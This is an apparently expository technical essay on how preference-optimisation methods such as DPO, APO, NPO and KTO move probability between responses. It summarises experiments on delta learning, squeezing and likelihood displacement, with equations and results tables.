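A demonstration gives training a target, while a preference pair gives it a direction, from the rejected response towards the chosen one. As the model learns to reproduce a demonstration, the SFT loss approaches its minimum and the updates shrink. Training on a pair can carry the model past both responses, so it can improve a model that is already better than either, but the pair contains no information about how far to go.

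Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* by measuring the number of bold section headings in a response, which a program can count. They added a request for bolded sections to every prompt, and Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 sections on average. To make training data, they asked the same model for an exact number of sections and checked the results automatically. They then trained copies of the model on 16,384 examples and counted the sections in responses to new prompts.

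| Training | Bold sections per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT on responses with 3 sections lowered the model's section count towards 3, while DPO on pairs that preferred 3 sections to 2 raised it to 81. In one sample, the count rose from 5 to 89 and nearly every word became a heading. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses reversed the effect, and pairs with equal counts left the model's count almost unchanged, so the increase came from the difference within each pair, not from DPO in general.

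A model with a single adjustable number shows a similar pattern. Suppose the number of sections follows a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with mean $\lambda$. The log-probability of $k$ sections is then $k\log\lambda-\lambda-\log k!$. For $k=3$ this peaks at $\lambda=3$, so SFT on responses with 3 sections stops there. In a pair, the terms without a factor of $k$ cancel, and the margin is

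$$m=(k_w-k_l)\log\frac{\lambda}{\lambda_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $k_w$ and $k_l$ are the counts in the chosen and rejected responses. If training prefers 3 sections to 2, the margin is $\log(\lambda/5.9)$, which grows without limit as $\lambda$ rises. Preferring 30 sections to 29 would give exactly the same margin. DPO's shrinking weight barely slows the climb: with $\beta=0.1$, it falls from 0.050 at the start to 0.044 when $\lambda$ reaches 80.

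Likelihood displacement is unavoidable in this example, because a model cannot move far beyond the chosen response without making that response less likely. By the time $\lambda$ reaches 20, the log-probability of 3 sections has fallen by 10.4 and that of 2 sections by 11.7.

In one row of the results, SFT on responses with 9 sections should have given an average near 9, but the average reached 24.6, perhaps because a few responses had runaway bolding. The Poisson model also makes extrapolation inevitable, since a single parameter sets the probability of every section count. If each response had its own logit, training on responses with 2 and 3 sections would not change the relative odds of 10 and 80 sections. In a real network, shared weights extend the effect to other responses, just as they make responses similar to the training examples more likely during SFT.

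### Gains from weak responses

Geng and colleagues also tested general ability, since more headings do not make a response better. They took UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses from many models, and removed every response from a model rated near or above Llama 3.2 3B in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes. They trained two Llama models on the rest. The table gives averages over eight benchmarks.

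| Model | Before training | SFT on chosen responses | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |

Two tests of instruction following accounted for more than half of the 8B model's drop in performance under SFT. Its scores on them fell from 78.2 to 59.9 and from 24.9 to 8.9, while DPO raised both slightly. DPO's average gain was only 0.6 points, so the better evidence for learning from pairs is the 8.4-point gap between the SFT and DPO runs, which used the same chosen responses.

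Another test used the 8B model's own responses as the chosen ones and responses from a 3B model from the same family as the rejected ones, so no chosen response could be better than what the 8B model already produced. DPO on these pairs raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3. DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2, and SFT on the 8B model's own responses lowered it to 62.7.

The largest experiment started from Tülu 3, a published recipe for turning Llama 3 base models into assistants. The Tülu team built its preference data by collecting responses from strong models to about 271,000 prompts and having GPT-4o score them, which cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter SFT model. They took every chosen response from one small model and every rejected response from the next smaller model in the same family, and used no judge to score them. The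 table gives averages over eleven benchmarks.

| Preference data | Model behind chosen responses | Model behind rejected responses | Tülu model after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | Several strong models | Several models | 63.0 |

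The best small pair performed about as well as the original data, since its lead of 0.4 is too small to mean much. The averages don't show that the small models are strong in some areas. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on MATH, compared with 31.2 for the Tülu SFT model, so its chosen responses could have taught mathematics as any stronger model's would. The smallest pair gives clearer evidence on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Its two Qwen models scored 66.2 and 39.2, both below the Tülu model's 76.0, yet training on their responses raised the Tülu model's score to 79.8.

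Model size was a reasonable substitute for a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels on 80.5% of the best pairs, and replacing those labels with GPT-4o's gave an average score of 62.9. The same Qwen pairs raised a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model from 50.0 to 55.0, while training on that model's own judged data gave 54.8.

Geng and colleagues studied how large the difference needs to be by building 21 datasets of responses from seven sizes of Qwen 2.5. GPT-4o scored samples of the responses from 1 to 5. The Tülu model's results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Once the chosen responses were about as good as the model's own, better ones added little. SFT helped only with responses from stronger models. SFT on the 72B model's responses helped less than DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model, although the Tülu model's earlier SFT on strong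 data may have left little for further SFT to add.

Two datasets made the model worse. Both paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected responses from another strong model, either 32B or 14B. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell. Geng and colleagues suggest that this fall is harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour.

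### The geometry of a difference

Geng and colleagues proved that two weak teachers can improve a stronger student in logistic regression. A model is a list of $d$ weights, $\theta$, that gives an input $x$ the label 1 with probability $\sigma(\theta\cdot x)$. The inputs are normally distributed, and the true label is determined by the sign of $\theta^*\cdot x$, where $\theta^*$ is a perfect model. Accuracy then depends only on the angle between a model's weights and $\theta^*$. Let $\alpha_0$ be the cosine of this angle for the student, and let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines for the teachers that supply the chosen and rejected labels, with $\alpha_c>\alpha_r$.

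Training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label, $y_c$, and lowers that of the worse teacher's label, $y_r$. If the student gives label 1 a probability of $p$, the two gradients are $(y_c-p)x$ and $(y_r-p)x$. The student's prediction cancels in the difference, which leaves $(y_c-y_r)x$. Inputs on which the teachers agree have no effect, and on average the student's weights move in the direction

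$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r$, which is positive however poor both teachers are. The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. The student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,(e_0\cdot e_v)>0$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's normalised weights and of $v$ at right angles to $\theta^*$. The condition fails only if the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own errors strongly enough. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the overlap is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs satisfy the condition once $d$ exceeds 2,000. The theorem also requires large batches, a small learning rate and a limited number of steps.

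The limit on steps matters because accuracy can peak very early and then fall. Suppose the student starts at 80.0% accuracy, and the student and both teachers have errors exactly at right angles to one another. Imitating the better teacher would lower the student's accuracy to 70%. Following the difference between the teachers raises it to a peak of 80.2% after the student moves about a tenth of the length of its original weights. Accuracy then falls towards 57%, below both teachers, because $v$ gradually dominates the original weights and is a poor classifier by itself.

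If the teachers make similar errors, those errors mostly cancel in $v$. When the teachers' errors have a correlation of 0.9 and the student's errors are still unrelated to them, the peak rises to 81.6% and the eventual accuracy to 69%. This may be one reason to pair models from the same family. Developers cannot tell from the pairs where the peak is, so they have to find it by testing. Geng and colleagues trained for one pass and used benchmark scores to choose the learning rate, $\beta$ and the number of pairs.

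### Irrelevant differences

The DPO stage of Olmo 3 uses this recipe with two Qwen3 models of very different sizes. Ettinger and colleagues found that it raised the 32B Olmo model's score from 75.8 to 81.9 on a programming benchmark and from 66.2 to 70.7 on a mathematics competition. But scores on two tests of precise instruction following fell, from 83.9 to 80.6 and from 37.0 to 34.4. Both scores also fell in the 7B model. The Qwen model that wrote the chosen responses scored 86.5 and 37.3 on these tests, higher than the 32B Olmo model before DPO, so the falls were not simply the result of imitating a weaker model.

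A pair contains every difference between its two responses, including ones that nobody meant to teach. This may partly explain why training on Geng and colleagues' best Qwen pairs lowered resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. Those pairs favoured the 3B Qwen model's responses over the 1.5B model's, and the 3B model was easier to jailbreak. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B Llama model resisted jailbreaks better than the 1B one, and training on the Llama pairs still lowered resistance to 82.0.

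Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, argue that a single pair of generators makes this problem systematic. Suppose one model uses bullet points in 90% of its responses and the other in 30%. If $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the two rates, someone who sees only whether each response has bullet points, and guesses at random when both or neither do, can identify the chosen response with accuracy

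$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

or 80% in this case. More data from the same two models does not weaken the cue. In a larger pool of generators, the model that likes bullet points supplies some chosen and some rejected responses, so the cue is less reliable.

Curci and colleagues regenerated the responses in an Olmo 2 preference dataset using one pair of models at a time. Training on the original data, which used several generators and a judge, raised a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Training on the single-pair data lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Yet during training, the implicit reward ranked the single-pair responses correctly far more often, which suggests that the models had learned an easier distinction. A simple classifier using only formatting separated chosen from rejected solutions to school mathematics problems perfectly for one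 pair of models and fairly well for another.

These results conflict with those of Geng and colleagues, whose single-pair data matched judged data on a 7B Olmo 2 model. The two studies used different student models and generators, and their response lengths also differed. In the Qwen pairs that Curci and colleagues used, the chosen response was longer about 82% of the time. In the best pairs from Geng and colleagues, chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and rejected ones 777, possibly because the smallest models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the limit, so their pairs may have lacked a useful contrast. Length is unlikely to explain everything, because their Olmo pairs had almost no length bias and also performed poorly.

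They also tried drawing responses from nine models, still without a judge. This improved three of four trained models compared with the average single pair, in one case raising the gain from 0.82 to 2.00 points. Judged data still did much better. The test does not isolate the effect of diversity, because the team ranked the nine models by their scores on three benchmarks that it also used for evaluation, but relied on model size for the single pairs.

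### Minimal revisions and poor chosen responses

Two years earlier, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) had proposed removing irrelevant differences from the pairs as they are created. Its method, contrastive learning from AI revisions (CLAIR), uses a response from the model in training as the rejected one and has a stronger model improve it with as few changes as possible. In one example, Llama 3 8B Instruct counted two Parisian restaurants in a table that listed three. GPT-4 Turbo's revision corrected the number and kept the outline of the answer.

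For comparison, the team had GPT-4 Turbo write fresh answers to the same 32,000 prompts and paired those with Llama's answers. The responses in the revised pairs shared about 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with about 24% in the fresh pairs. A third dataset contained judged responses from other models, and about 80% of its chosen responses came from models weaker than Llama 3 8B.

That third dataset raises a separate problem. If a model usually writes responses worth 9 out of 10, and a pair contains responses worth 8 and 6, the label is right but raising the probability of the chosen response may make the model worse. DPO leaves open whether the chosen response rises or falls, whereas anchored preference optimisation (APO) specifies which. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ as the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, its two main losses are

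$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}}=-\sigma(r_w)+\sigma(r_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}}=\sigma(r_w)-\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, while APO-down lowers both but lowers the rejected one more. At the start of training, the two terms of APO-down cancel for the chosen response, so only the rejected one is directly pushed down. As the margin between the responses grows, the term that rewards the margin flattens, and the other term begins to lower the chosen response too.

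D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for 18 passes and tested it on two versions of a set of hard questions with known answers. The table gives the average change in score over the 18 checkpoints, first for the June 2024 version and then for the August version.

| Objective | Revised answers chosen | Fresh answers chosen | Mostly weaker answers chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on chosen responses | −0.9 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 2.7 | −1.6 / 0.4 |
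| DPO | −1.7 / 2.8 | −6.9 / −4.4 | −0.7 / 2.9 |
| APO-zero | 2.9 / 4.4 | −2.7 / −12.0 | −2.0 / 1.3 |
| APO-down | −5.2 / −3.6 | −12.5 / 0.2 | 0.6 / 3.5 |

GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses in both of the first two datasets, but DPO did 5 to 7 points better when those responses were revisions than when they were fresh answers. With fresh answers, SFT was the best method, since imitation does not exaggerate every difference between the two writers. A large gap in quality is therefore not enough to make a pair useful. Even with revisions, DPO lowered the average score on the June questions.

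The best APO loss depended on how good the chosen responses were compared with the model's own. APO-zero worked best with revisions from a stronger model, and APO-down worked best with responses mostly from weaker ones. A fall in the probability of the chosen response can therefore be part of improving a model that already does better, although lowering that probability does not determine which responses become more likely instead.

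### Pairs that agree on values

In the bold-section experiment, training on pairs with equal numbers of sections left the model's count almost unchanged. Bhatia and colleagues found something similar for values. After SFT had established their models' stances on political questions, they applied PPO, DPO and SimPO to two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, and the stances mostly persisted. On immigration, for example, training on UltraFeedback lowered the average probability of a neutral answer by 0.10 with PPO, 0.12 with DPO and 0.17 with SimPO. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, but not all of them were, since SimPO raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27.

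The team attributes the stability to the pairs themselves, in which the chosen and rejected responses usually expressed similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. To test this, they had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write a supportive and an opposing response to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one side or the other.

With these pairs, DPO could change a model's stance considerably. When the labels favoured support for immigration, the average probability of a supportive answer from a 3B Llama model rose by 0.53. SimPO raised it by 0.15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because of its KL penalty, since a weaker penalty allowed larger shifts. When the labels favoured opposition, which was rare after SFT, DPO shifted the model only partly towards that stance.

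A simple explanation for this asymmetry is that equal changes in log-odds have unequal effects on probability. An increase of 2.5 raises a stance's probability from 40% to 89%, but from 5% to only 39%. Reversing a stance set by SFT therefore takes a larger change in log-odds than reinforcing one that is already common, and it requires pairs that differ in that stance. Bhatia and colleagues instead attribute the asymmetry to DPO's gradient, which they describe as strongest when the reference model already finds the chosen response likely. But the weight on a pair depends on the margin, which starts at zero for every pair.

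## What lowering one response does to all the others

A negative term makes one response less likely without specifying which others should become more likely. Since the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, the others must together gain whatever the rejected response loses. Which ones gain depends on the probabilities the model already assigns and on how the network represents the responses.

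### One step against one answer

In the three-answer example, A is right, B is the wrong answer that training pushes down, and C is another wrong answer. Suppose training has no positive term and only lowers B's probability. If the model starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for A, B and C, a step of size 1 against the gradient of B's log-probability adds 0.3 to A's logit, subtracts 0.5 from B's and adds 0.2 to C's. The table shows the result, along with the same step from a model that already gives B a low probability.

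| | A (right) | B (pushed down) | C (other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B common, before | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| B common, after | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| B rare, before | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| B rare, after | 0.23 | 0.002 | 0.77 |

When B is common, its probability falls by 0.18, and about two thirds of that goes to A. When B is rare, it has almost no probability to lose, but A still falls from 0.30 to 0.23, even though the objective contains no term for A. C gains 0.08, about nine tenths of it from A.

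This happens because the step raises each of the other logits by that answer's own probability. Lowering B's logit alone would keep the ratio of A to C fixed, and both would gain a little. The actual step adds 0.69 to C's logit but only 0.30 to A's, so the more probable answer pulls further ahead. For a small step against B, any other answer $i$ gains probability if

$$p_i+p_B>\sum_j p_j^2$$

and loses it if the inequality is reversed. The sum on the right is larger when the model concentrates its probability on a few answers. It is 0.38 when B is common and 0.57 when B is rare, while the left side for A is 0.80 and 0.31.

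In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) describe a "squeezing effect". They proved that, for a softmax classifier with fixed features, a training step against one answer always lowers that answer's probability and raises that of the most probable other answer. The remaining answers tend to lose probability if the distribution is concentrated, and they lose most if the penalised answer was already unlikely. A language model's distribution is often concentrated, because pretraining leaves it with a few likely next tokens at many points in a text and tens of thousands of very unlikely ones.

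The effect may help explain why DPO often works better with on-policy data. A model seldom samples responses to which it assigns very low probability, so lowering the probability of its own rejected responses tends to do less damage to the others. Responses written by people or other models can have any probability under the model being trained, including a very low one.

The positive half of a DPO update can prevent squeezing. If the step that lowers the rare token B also raises A, the probability terms in the two gradients cancel, and A's probability rises from 0.30 to 0.54. But this cancellation requires both tokens to follow the same text. Once the chosen and rejected responses diverge, the model predicts their next tokens in different contexts, and the terms no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge this limit and leave the interaction between the increase and the decrease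 to later work.

### Where the probability went in trained models

To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs at a time. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of the chosen and rejected responses, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and unrelated sentences. Almost all of these became less likely during DPO on fixed pairs. The probability of the rejected response fell faster than that of its rephrasings, while the probability of the chosen response fell more slowly than that of its rephrasings. Even the rephrasings of the chosen response became less likely, although SFT on the chosen responses had at first made them more likely.

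To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the model's most probable token at every position in each chosen response. The sum of these values rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes over the data. By comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90. The model now gave much more probability to its top next token, whether or not that token belonged to a good response. They suggest that this could explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

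Each prediction starts from the chosen response's earlier words, so the sum measures how concentrated the model's predictions are, not the probability of any text the model would write. A fall in the log-probability of a particular reply also does not show that the model's actual replies got worse, because a model would almost never produce a particular hundred-word reply verbatim, before or after training.

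More SFT before DPO sped up the decline. The team compared runs with no SFT, one pass and ten passes, and the tracked responses lost probability fastest after ten. This fits the theory, since longer SFT concentrates the model's distribution more. Ren notes that the supporting experiments used at most medium-sized datasets and models of about 3 billion parameters.

### When the chosen response resembles the rejected one

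Squeezing is one cause of likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response's probability falls while the margin grows. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found another in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, for instance because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

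In their simplest experiment, a model had to agree or disagree with statements using a single token. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs, and notable tokens whose probability rose.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Tokens that gained |
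|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

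Squeezing cannot be the cause here, because both tokens follow the same prompt, so the probability terms cancel. If every token had an independent logit, the preferred one would always gain. In a real network, each token has a vector of weights, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the hidden embedding, a vector the network computes from the preceding text. A training step on the pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's weights minus the rejected token's weights. Any token whose weights point in that direction gains, regardless of its meaning.

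Suppose a model is trained to prefer "No" to "Never", and tokens have two features, one for affirmation and one for plain wording. "No" has the values −1 and 1, "Never" has −2 and 0, and "Yes" has 2 and 1. The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1), so moving the hidden embedding by that amount adds 3 to the logit of "Yes", 0 to that of "No" and −2 to that of "Never". If the model initially gave "No" a probability of 0.85, "Never" 0.05 and "Yes" 0.10, the new values are about 0.30, 0.002 and 0.70. The loss falls because "No" is now 126 times as likely as "Never" instead of 17 times. But "Yes" gains the most probability, because both features that distinguish "No" from "Never" also favour "Yes". Training also adjusts the tokens' own weights, which favours the preferred token, so displacement occurs only if the effect of shared features is stronger.

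For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

$$\mathrm{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. To test the measure, the team divided UltraFeedback by score into subsets of 512 pairs and ran DPO on each. Training on higher-scoring subsets consistently caused more displacement, and training on the lowest-scoring ones made the chosen responses more likely. The subsets were all the same size, so the amount of data does not explain the pattern.

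The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement. This helps reconcile these results with those of D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who found that minimally revised pairs worked better than pairs with a fresh answer. Two responses can share many words and still have clearly different representations in the network, while those of two differently worded refusals may be much the same. Pairs with a longer rejected response also tend to score higher, because the dot product of two hidden embeddings is nearly always positive.

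### Training on refusals that made refusals rarer

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. For each request, they sampled two responses from the model itself, and a classifier marked each as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as better, and a reward model broke ties. Since both models already refused most of the time, more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals, one labelled better than the other.

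DPO on these pairs cut Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on test requests fell similarly. The training had no competing aim, such as keeping the models helpful, that could explain the drop. It lowered the probability of one refusal relative to another, and some of the lost probability went to compliance, much as "Yes" gained probability when training favoured "No" over "Never".

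Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals had the highest length-adjusted CHES scores, and training on either kind of pair alone also made refusals rarer. When the team kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, most of which contrasted a refusal with compliance, the models refused more often than before training. The benefit lasted when the team kept up to 15% of the pairs but disappeared when they kept more.

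The models in this experiment generated the responses themselves, so on-policy data did not prevent the failure. Training against very unlikely responses can cause squeezing. Sampling from the model avoids this, but it can also produce many pairs of nearly interchangeable responses.

Lowering the probability of a text in one context can also raise it in another. The dot product that determines SFT's side effects applies here with its sign reversed, so other text becomes more likely if its gradient points the opposite way to that of the lowered text. In *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, Roger (2023) trained a small Pythia model that saw certain passwords only in examples that discouraged it from producing them. In other contexts, the model guessed those passwords 13% more often than chance. A model may therefore still learn from secret or dangerous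 text that it is penalised for producing.

### A loss with no lower bound

The simplest negative objective is to minimise $\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$, which is SFT with the sign reversed. It has no lower bound, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The gradient pushing the response down does not weaken either. In the three-answer example, five steps against the rare B reduce its probability to less than two in a million, but they also reduce A from 0.30 to 0.014 and leave C with nearly all the probability. B was already negligible after the first step, so the later steps mainly move probability from A to C.

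DPO's weight, $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, limits this by shrinking as the margin $m$ grows, and the loss cannot fall below zero. With $\beta=0.1$, however, the weight drops to a tenth of its initial value only when the margin reaches about 29, and by then the odds between the two responses have changed by a factor of several trillion.

The weight also depends on how far the model has moved from the reference model, not on how likely the rejected response is. At the start of training it is $\beta/2$ for every pair, so DPO gives a near miss the same weight as nonsense that the model would never produce. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of vision-language models, calls such nonsense an "easy negative" and attributes squeezing to these cases, where DPO's weight often doesn't reduce the gradient enough. On this account, squeezing comes from the unregulated negative gradient rather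 than from preference optimisation itself.

### Changing the starting point or adding an SFT term

If squeezing is worst when the rejected response is unlikely, one remedy is to make that response more likely before training against it. Ren and Sutherland did this by running two passes of SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses, followed by ordinary DPO. They compared the result with a model that had SFT on only the chosen responses before the same DPO. Before DPO, the new model won only 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT, as expected after training on inferior responses. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% of those judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. The other responses also lost probability more slowly. SFT makes near misses more likely anyway, and this side effect was useful here because DPO later made them less likely again.

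Adding an SFT term on the chosen response gives that response a larger gradient coefficient than the rejected one, without changing the starting model. The term's loss rises whenever the chosen response loses probability. Pang and colleagues gained 11.3 points on school mathematics by adding it to DPO. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals, but Razin and colleagues got a larger increase by filtering the pairs. The SFT term protects the chosen response's probability, but the pair still pushes the model in an unhelpful direction.

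### Weights that fade with the rejected response

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) removes the chosen response from the DPO loss and keeps the rejected one. Developers use it mainly for unlearning, which means removing particular information from a trained model. As Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) write it in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, the loss is

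$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,d_\theta(y_l)\big)$$

where $d_\theta(y_l)$ is the rejected response's change in log-probability from the reference model. The gradient is that of the plain negative objective multiplied by $2\sigma(\beta d_\theta(y_l))$. This weight starts at 1 and approaches zero as the response becomes less likely. With $\beta=0.1$ it is 0.54 after a fall of 10 in log-probability and 0.09 after a fall of 30. DPO's weight can shrink because the chosen response has risen, whereas this one depends only on the response that training is pushing down.

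In the three-answer example, five NPO steps against the rare B with $\beta=1$ leave A's probability at 0.15, compared with 0.014 without the weight. A still loses half of its probability, so the weight slows the squeezing without reversing it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced NPO in *Negative Preference Optimization* and tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget facts about fictional authors. The paper reports reasonable results when forgetting half of the training data, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth.

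### Separate weights for good and bad examples

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues introduced in *KTO* (2024), needs no pairs and can weight good and bad examples differently. Each example is a single response with a label of desirable or undesirable. Up to a constant, the losses are

$$-\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(d_\theta(y)-z_0)\big)\quad\text{and}\quad-\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-d_\theta(y))\big)$$

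for desirable and undesirable responses. The reference point $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model and the reference model, and the developer sets $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ separately. The size of the gradient coefficient is $\lambda\beta\sigma(u)\sigma(-u)$, where $u=\beta(d_\theta(y)-z_0)$. It peaks when $d_\theta(y)$ equals $z_0$ and fades in both directions. An undesirable response therefore receives little push once it has become very unlikely relative to the reference model, but also if it has become much more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that KTO could match DPO with up to 90% fewer desirable examples. The separate weights made this possible, since a developer can raise $\lambda_D$ to compensate for a shortage of good responses.

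Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization as Probabilistic Inference*, control the negative term with a KL penalty instead of a fading weight. Their method, often called PMPO, maximises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{p_a}[\log\pi_\theta(y)]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_r}[\log\pi_\theta(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

Here $p_a$ and $p_r$ are the distributions of accepted and rejected responses, and $\alpha$ divides the weight between them. The KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from RLHF's. It averages over the reference model's responses, so it acts like SFT on those responses and raises the probability of anything the reference model would produce.

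Collecting the terms for each response shows when the objective has an optimum. The total coefficient of $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ is

$$\alpha\,p_a(y)-(1-\alpha)\,p_r(y)+\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

If the coefficient is positive for every response, the best policy gives each one a probability proportional to its coefficient. If it is negative for any response, the objective has no upper bound, and training can keep improving it by driving that response's probability towards zero. Suppose the reference model is right half the time, the rejected responses are its wrong samples, and $\alpha=0$, so training uses no good examples. Each wrong response is twice as common in $p_r$ as under the reference model, so $\beta$ must be at least 2 to keep the coefficients from being negative. The best policy is right 75% of the time with $\beta=3$ and always right with $\beta=2$.

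The other good responses keep their relative probabilities in this example because the penalty restores probability in proportion to what each response had under the reference model. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that a policy can learn from rejected examples alone if the KL penalty is strong enough. The calculation depends on the rejected responses coming from the reference model. A rejected response that the reference model would almost never produce gets almost no support from the penalty, so no practical value of $\beta$ makes its coefficient positive.

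### A role that changes during training

These remedies treat the negative term the same way throughout training. Wang and colleagues question whether its effect stays constant. They accept the squeezing analysis for a single step, but argue that it may not describe a whole run in which positive and negative terms interact. Tracking probabilities cannot settle this, because it shows the combined effect of both terms.

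Their method, endpoint probing, works backwards from the finished model. They collect its responses to a set of held-out prompts, which they call endpoints. At each earlier checkpoint, they compute the gradient of the SFT loss on these endpoints and take its dot product with the gradient of one part of the training objective:

$$\delta=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$$

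Gradients add, so the positive and negative terms of the objective each get a score, and the two scores sum to the score of the whole objective. A positive score means a small step on that term would make the final model's responses more likely. The scores closely matched the change in the endpoint loss after an actual update.

For NPO, the score was positive at every checkpoint. Pushing down unwanted responses therefore moved the model steadily towards its final behaviour, even though the data didn't show what it should say instead. Wang and colleagues describe this as shaping an implicit target, in line with earlier work on training with only negative examples in mathematics.

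The results for DPO depended on the prompts. The team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on UltraFeedback. On held-out prompts from the same dataset, the positive term accounted for most of the effect, and the negative term made no clear contribution to it. On prompts from another collection, the positive term moved the model towards the endpoints early in training, while the negative term moved it away. Later these directions reversed. The same reversal occurred in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model between steps 120 and 150.

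The late phase resembles the bold-section experiment. Once DPO has moved a model past the chosen responses, raising their probability pulls it back, while lowering the probability of the rejected ones pushes it further in the same direction. Squeezing may also contribute, since a negative step tends to raise whatever is already likely, and the endpoints are mostly the final model's most likely responses. The signs stayed the same when the researchers sampled the endpoints at random instead of always taking the most probable token.

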